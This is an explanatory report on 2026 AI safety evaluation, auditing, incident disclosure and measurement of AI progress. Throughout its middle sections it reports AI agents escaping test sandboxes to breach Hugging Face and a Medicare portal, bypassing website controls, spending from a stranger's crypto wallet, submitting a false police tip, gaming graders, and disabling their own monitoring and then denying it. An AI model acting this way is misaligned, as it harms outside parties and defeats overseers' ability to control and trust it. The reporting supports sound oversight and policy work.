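OpenAI's testers complained of short deadlines in 2025. In late July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days with a new model when they used to get weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit.

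A usage limit can restrict testing as much as a deadline. Suppose a hypothetical developer allows 600 test conversations a day, shared equally among three groups. Each group can run 1,000 conversations in five days. If a group finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. The group could lower that bound to 0.1% by testing for fifteen days, or by using the full daily limit alone for five. The number of days a tester had is therefore a poor measure of access unless the developer also publishes the usage limit.

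Hard tests are also becoming expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a tougher version of a popular cybersecurity test that would require models to exploit serious software flaws nobody has made public. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running the models. One AI company dismissed this and told him its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, though models under test had broken into another company's systems that same month.

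Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks the short deadlines, limited access and high costs all arise because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report, or insists on another two weeks, may not get the next model. That risk can influence evaluators even if the company never threatens them. But this is an argument about incentives. Showing that an evaluator softened its work takes other evidence, and METR has provided some about itself.

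### METR's study of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR examined each company as a whole and did not tie the work to the release of a particular model. The procedure had four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
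2. METR tested the models and combined the results with public documents and the findings of a separate exercise probing Anthropic's safeguards.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions the agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. An agent needs all three to cause harm, so an evaluator can rule out a danger by showing that any one of them is missing.

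METR used this scheme to conclude that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one. All three elements were plausible for a small deployment, but the conclusion about a robust one depended on the agents not yet having the means.

METR acknowledges the procedure's weaknesses. A company could withdraw at any point before approving its information, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. If five companies had started and the one with the worst problems had left, readers would have seen the same list of four participants.

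Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted a removal in the report only when it judged the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting detail was cut without a note. It set a fairly high bar for contesting removals. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment.

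Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. More unusually, METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected such choices, which supports Lawrence Chan's point. The companies also give METR access and tokens (the units of text in which developers measure model use), which it uses for both research and evaluations. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that a company changed any of them.

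METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier for the companies to take part, but makes it harder for customers to reward the more careful ones.

### Proposals for auditing

In January 2026, before METR's study began, Brundage and colleagues proposed something closer to financial auditing. Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They would examine training processes and governance records, interview staff, and look at the company's internal use of AI as well as its products. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction and self-harm.

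The proposal has four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level for all frontier developers. They recommend that the most advanced companies move soon to level 2, where auditors have more access, rely less on the company's word and assess the whole organisation more fully. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Current reviews are far from this. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith.

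To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties and would standardise contracts so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting the new job. A supervisory body, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

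Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire, because a company may change a model, the software around it or its safeguards within days of an audit. Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when one of them changed. METR's report, for example, appeared in May but described the companies' agents as they had been in February and March.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that might do more business if companies adopted its proposal, including METR and Apollo Research. The proposal would improve access and independence, but it would not make the tests more valid. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it claimed to have run without learning whether those tests predict harm. Other checks, such as asking which of a company's systems its monitoring covers, need no advances in the science. That question turned out to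 matter in the summer of 2026.

### Risk before public release

A test just before public release can come too late, because the developer may already have been using the model in its own work for months, which is called internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this can be riskier than public use. Companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards, and may let them change experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Companies can also change an internal model continuously, without a release date to prompt another review.

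Laws cover companies' internal use of AI systems unevenly. In their January 2026 review, Kwon and Casper found that California's and New York's laws both require quarterly summaries about internal use, but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined and give regulators no independent way to verify the summaries. European rules appear to cover many internal systems, though they exempt those that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A proposed US federal law would apply its penalties only to systems released outside the company. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site.

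In September 2026, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside the companies often hadn't gone through much safety testing. He also suspected that the tests companies publish didn't reflect how they actually used their models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He spoke after a summer of incidents, most of which happened during training or testing.

### The breach of Hugging Face

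On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

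Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. The company had been running a hard cybersecurity test, with reduced safeguards, to measure the limits of what the models could do. The models escaped their isolated environment and searched other companies' systems for the answers. OpenAI (2026) later clarified that the more advanced of the models involved was a research prototype that it had never meant to release. A test scheduled around a public launch would therefore not have covered it.

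OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, traces much of the behaviour to the design of the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages to one another. Many agents already had the answer they needed, but kept working on the break-in for days because public documents suggested that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not, so the extra work gained them nothing. The test's poor design therefore contributed to real harm, beyond the misleading scores that such flaws usually produce.

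OpenAI had earlier warnings:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.
- **July 5.** After an outage, security staff opened an incident and began repairs. The leaders of that response did not know about the messages or did not grasp their significance.
- **July 8.** With testing under way again, agents regained access to the internet.
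- **July 19.** OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Staff connected the two events the next day.

In a July statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. In August one of its security engineers, Michael Dalton, said at a conference that staff had not realised the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both accounts could be true if the alert revealed unusual activity and Hugging Face's announcement helped staff understand it.

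OpenAI has not fully explained why the warning from late May did not reach the people who needed it in July, and was still reviewing its procedures in August. Someone noticed a sign of trouble in time, but it isn't clear whether they lacked the time, authority or information to follow it up. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some complicated forms of cheating, which it thinks may have contributed to the models' behaviour. Yoshua Bengio similarly argued in a September essay that a scoring program that does not detect cheating rewards it and makes it more likely next time.

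OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it had not affected customer data. METR and the research group Redwood Research independently investigated the models' behaviour and published their findings the same day as OpenAI's account. OpenAI had said in July that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". Companies evidently have to trade speed against safety during research as well as at launch, though nothing published shows that haste caused this breach.

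Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He praised OpenAI's cooperation but argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). His company also complained that when its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff used an open model on their own computers instead.

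Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said public release was "just no longer the important barrier for harm" because a misaligned model could already do damage during training or internal tests. Axios reported that some evaluators therefore want outside testing while a model is still in training. That would have been early enough for the Hugging Face case, but it would also mean running risky tests on models that nobody yet understands well, so it is safer only if the test environment can contain the model.

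### OpenAI's 19 published cases

After the breach, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour and began listing cases on a public page. It had listed 19 by October 16, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The earliest was from January and the latest from October 6, but most happened in May or June, months before OpenAI discovered or disclosed them.

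In one June case, which OpenAI rated critical, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning repeatedly raised the question of whether this was ethical. Another AI model, which was grading the work, marked some of the resulting answers correct. In a different case, a model made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the October case, a model working as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

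OpenAI has since blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. Some evaluations or reinforcement learning had therefore gone unmonitored, and an auditor with a list of monitored systems could have found the gap.

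On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). Persistence might explain why an agent removes an obstacle to its task, but it explains the denial less naturally.

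The published cases are incomplete. Outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, starting in mid-May. OpenAI had known for weeks, and said it had not disclosed the edits because the incident was similar to those it had already shared (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). In September, Fortune (2026) reported that further outside research had linked the agents to more sites.

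Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. The difference probably reflects how much each company had published, so it is not evidence that Anthropic's agents behaved worse.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented delay concerns Australia. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

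OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. In the email, it said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted any data.

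The government was slow too. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email.

| OpenAI incident in 2026 | Date | OpenAI noticed | OpenAI disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | July 10 to 13 | July 19 | July 21 |
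| **Medicare portal** | June 19 | by August 12 | September 10 |
| **Cryptocurrency wallet** | June 26 | September | mid-October |

Finding the Medicare breach took up to 54 of the 83 days before the email, and deciding what to tell the victim took at least 29. Better monitoring could shorten the time to detection, but the delay after that depended on company policy. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

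Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). His government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

### Claude on real websites

Outside evaluators can also cause incidents. On July 30, Anthropic announced that some of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic named the partner as Irregular, the company whose "Elite" problems the leading models still cannot solve. Irregular said it had fixed the fault and was developing new standards for such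 tests.

A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the number of cases to four, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A small outside test can't reliably find events this rare. Anthropic's first review had covered more than 141,000 cybersecurity test records. Even if ten of those had contained an attack on a real system, an evaluator who saw 1,000 at random would have had about a 7% chance of seeing one.

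The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but this only partly explains their behaviour. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic considered the actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept to their assigned exercises, did not coordinate with other agents or try to hide evidence, and in some cases tried to stop. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

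On October 9 Anthropic reported a wider set of incidents from its evaluations and internal use. Claude had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms it should not have, and bypassed restrictions on public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies, which Anthropic notified (Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026)). In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026)).

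In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, saying that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched a description. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

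Anthropic's description of the impact seems fair for the cases it found. But the harm was small partly because of what the models happened to do and where they did it, and the company could not have limited the damage from a false tip it did not know about. By the time Anthropic published these cases, it and OpenAI had paused some training while they improved their safeguards.

### What companies have to report

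Most of these disclosures were voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not cover OpenAI's incidents and that legislators should expand them. California's SB 53, for example, makes loss of control over a model reportable when it causes an injury, and no published account of these cases mentions one.

OpenAI said in September that it was developing its own framework for reporting such incidents. A company that writes its own rules can still decide, as OpenAI did with the German wiki, that a new case is too similar to earlier ones to mention. Those repeated cases matter most for estimating how often agents misbehave.

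## Measuring the pace of AI progress, autumn 2026

Companies use safety findings about the models they have tested to plan ahead, so they need to know how fast their models are improving. Suppose a company's best model scores 20 points below the level at which the company expects a dangerous ability to appear. Its models have been gaining 20 points a year, so it schedules its next full review in twelve months. If the pace has doubled without anyone noticing, a new model reaches that level after six months, and the company relies on a finding that is no longer true for the six months before the review.

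### Anthropic's three measurements

In September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic proposed three figures that any leading developer could publish. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents, and the use of computing power. Anthropic also gave its own numbers, which 박정환 (2026) summarises in Korean in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

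In August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. These shares don't measure speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Research could go much faster if Claude's help also shortened the other work, or no faster if everyone was waiting for a training run to finish. An AI model rates how automated the work is, so outsiders would also need to check its ratings.

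Anthropic reported that its monitoring covered 100% of agents' actions and blocked 0.002% of them, and that people reviewed about 50 cases a week. About 30,000 agents were active at once on a single internal platform. Coverage is worth publishing, given the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring before the summer's incidents, but it does not show how much a monitor misses. Suppose a monitor sees ten million actions and correctly blocks 200. If those are 90% of the bad actions, about 22 got through, but if they are only 10%, 1,800 did. To measure the catch rate, someone would have to plant known misbehaviour and count how often the monitor caught it.

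Safety research used 6% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development in one week of July. A week is a small sample, because a large training run lowers the percentage even if safety work stays the same. The figure also depends on what the company counts as safety research. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators to monitor such figures. Yet that autumn, before METR had reached any conclusion in its assessment, the company dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between safety and capabilities.

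### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR mainly wanted to know how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. From August 12 to October 29, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

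The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Such an index uses all the results together to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Testers can then compare models tested on different benchmarks, and add harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate.

In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was about 1.7 on public models alone, and a sceptic could still argue from those that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding the newer unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9 and made that argument hard to defend.

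The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choices METR made in the analysis. Under other choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of this spread arises because the scale depends on how difficult each benchmark is assumed to be. In an invented example, a company's best model scores 100, then 110 a year later and 130 the year after that. The pace of progress appears to have doubled, from 10 points a year to 20. But if the benchmarks that separate 110 from 130 are less difficult than assumed, the last rise might be worth only 12 points. The pace would then have increased by a factor of 1.2, on the same test results. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR found most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fit the data about equally well.

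When the analysis included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the first explanation is right, the estimate of 1.9 would be too high.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. Across that range, a safety finding that should have lasted the company in the opening example a year would last four to nine months. The team also drew on evidence other than the index, and their conclusion applies to tasks whose results a program or a model can grade. Anthropic may have sped up much less on messier work.

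METR notes that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the baseline too low and exaggerate the later rise. A near-doubling of the pace also has a precedent. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's own index, across all developers, began rising 90% faster in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. A jump of this size alone is therefore not a sign that AI has begun to improve itself.

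### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

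The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher said that coding a single idea used to take up to two days, so some experiments never happened, but that staff now test far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right, since the developers in its 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

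A twelvefold gain for each researcher could still be compatible with a doubling for the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in a personal analysis. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each used to contribute half of all progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, then

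0.5 + 0.5 = 1 becomes 0.5 + 1.5 = 2,

and methods must be improving three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra adds that easy discoveries run out sooner at the higher pace, and arrives at roughly tenfold.

The agreement with the polls is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answer depends so heavily on the starting figure. Under the same simple assumptions, and before allowing for easy discoveries running out, researchers would have to work about 2.6 times as fast to bring the overall pace to 1.3 times the old one, and 25 times as fast to bring it to three times. METR considered both paces possible.

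Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for the pace of AI progress. The company reaches it when it observes or expects capabilities advancing twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Cotra interpreted METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

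### Two versions of the August risk report

Three months earlier, in the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. In it, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

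The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which is most of the information when an estimate is close to a threshold. An estimate of 1.97 that could be off by 0.3 either way is compatible with any value from 1.67 to 2.27. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

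METR had found a similar weakness in the previous risk report, which Anthropic published in February. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed that a catastrophe from automated research was very unlikely, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It thought the report's own evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing response as negative. METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which had become the main issue by August.

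### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast training methods are improving, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

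Readers can therefore follow the argument from benchmark scores to the figure of 1.9, but not the argument that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration. They also cannot check METR's finding that there is no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, and any forecast for 2027 depends on that finding. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Anthropic said it removed the information because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but defended them because the details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up. The concern is real, since describing what made one company twice as fast could spread the acceleration that the assessment was meant to measure. But secrecy also protects a company's lead over its rivals, and Anthropic, which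 was preparing to sell shares to the public, decided alone what to remove.

Two later disclosures suggest that companies can publish more than Anthropic had. On November 22, OpenAI released figures on its training progress that it admitted would help competitors see where it stood. Anthropic followed on December 4 with a similar curve. The curve includes three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, according to a Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

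### Pretraining loss and OpenAI's proposed limits

Both companies published pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next in the unseen text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI calls this quantity log-perplexity and measures it on a fixed sample of its own code.

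overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI counts in the usual way, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability would be about 50%. Small changes in the number have evidently gone with large changes in what models can do, but nobody predicted which ability would appear at which value.

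In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers commit to stopping at an agreed limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One suggested milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Loss has some advantages for setting such a limit, because researchers can measure it before they teach a model to act as an assistant or an agent, and it has remained informative while many benchmarks have saturated.

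*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. The earlier line is nearly flat because little of the progress in those years came from pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The gains between them came mostly from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI's sample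 of unseen text is small, and over the period the company changed how its models divide text into tokens.

Tokens are a bigger problem when comparing companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a phrase, each with a total loss of 1.8. If one splits the phrase into two tokens, its loss is 0.9 per token. If the other splits it into three, its loss is 0.6 per token, which makes it look far more advanced. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, as long as the companies also used the same text. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights.

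### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the fullest reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes OpenAI's disclosure and calls loss an excellent research tool, but raises three objections to using it as a limit.

**It misses reinforcement learning.** Pretraining loss does not register what a model learns later, when training rewards it for solving problems. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with losses as OpenAI measured them:

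| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | about 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. These numbers are the most persuasive evidence in the exchange, but the models all date from 2024 and 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so loss may have become a better guide to overall ability.

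**Developers could manipulate the measure.** They could change how they train a model, or the format of the test, so that the model's loss looks worse while its abilities stay almost the same. For example, a developer could leave the kind of code that appears in the test out of pretraining, then teach it in the next stage. Developers normally want their models to look strong, but a limit would give them a reason to make a model look weak. Index scores have the same weakness, since a company could train a model to do badly on benchmarks. In reply to a similar criticism, Davidmanheim argued that loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agreed that a company could do it quite easily on purpose.

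**A limit that counted only pretraining could push companies towards riskier methods.** A company at the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI suspects that its own training similarly contributed to the Hugging Face breach. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites a related point from Anthropic's post, that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train and so advance quickly once the limit rose.

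A limit on computing power would not solve this. McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train. That fits METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute.

### A combined set of measures

Kaplan proposes tracking loss, a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Tracking all four would have caught the case in the table, because o3's index score would have stood out even though its loss did not. Anthropic says it will share data with OpenAI and others.

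Companies would still have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict. If crossing any one limit meant stopping, a flaw in a single measure could halt a harmless project. If a company had to stop only after crossing all four, it could keep going by manipulating whichever measure was easiest to manipulate. Some of the added measures are also unreliable. METR had eleven weeks of privileged access, yet its figure for acceleration at Anthropic could plausibly be 1.3 or 3. A model that recognises a test of evasion may not show what it can do.

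OpenAI's position allows for most of this. Pachocki had already mentioned "other measurements", and when critics raised the problem of tokens in November, three OpenAI staff members replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. Zach Stein-Perlman raised a deeper objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, writing that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume after such a limit, and that a way is unlikely to appear soon. Under OpenAI's plan, developers could continue only once their monitoring was good enough, and they would need a valid test of monitoring to know whether it was.

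## Delayed training and the dispute over slowing down, 2026

Leading AI companies sometimes delay their own training for safety, despite the pressure to launch and while their rivals carry on. In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training twice, and Anthropic put off the start of its next model. Earlier that year, however, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause, citing competition as one of its reasons.

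### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outpaced its safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this commitment and reports that the company dropped it from version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

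Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy paired capability levels with the safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from its own safety roadmap. It also provides for risk reports and outside reviews of them, and adds an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

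Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that dropping the pause reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. On this reasoning, a pause by one developer achieves little if the others keep going.

Anthropic publicly gave competition as a reason for dropping a safety commitment, which is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure. Much of the earlier evidence came from anonymous staff. The statement does not show that Anthropic went on to train a model that the old policy would have stopped.

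*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The company had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but the post concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding. A conditional promise can still restrain rivals, but only if they know the condition and can tell whether it has been met.

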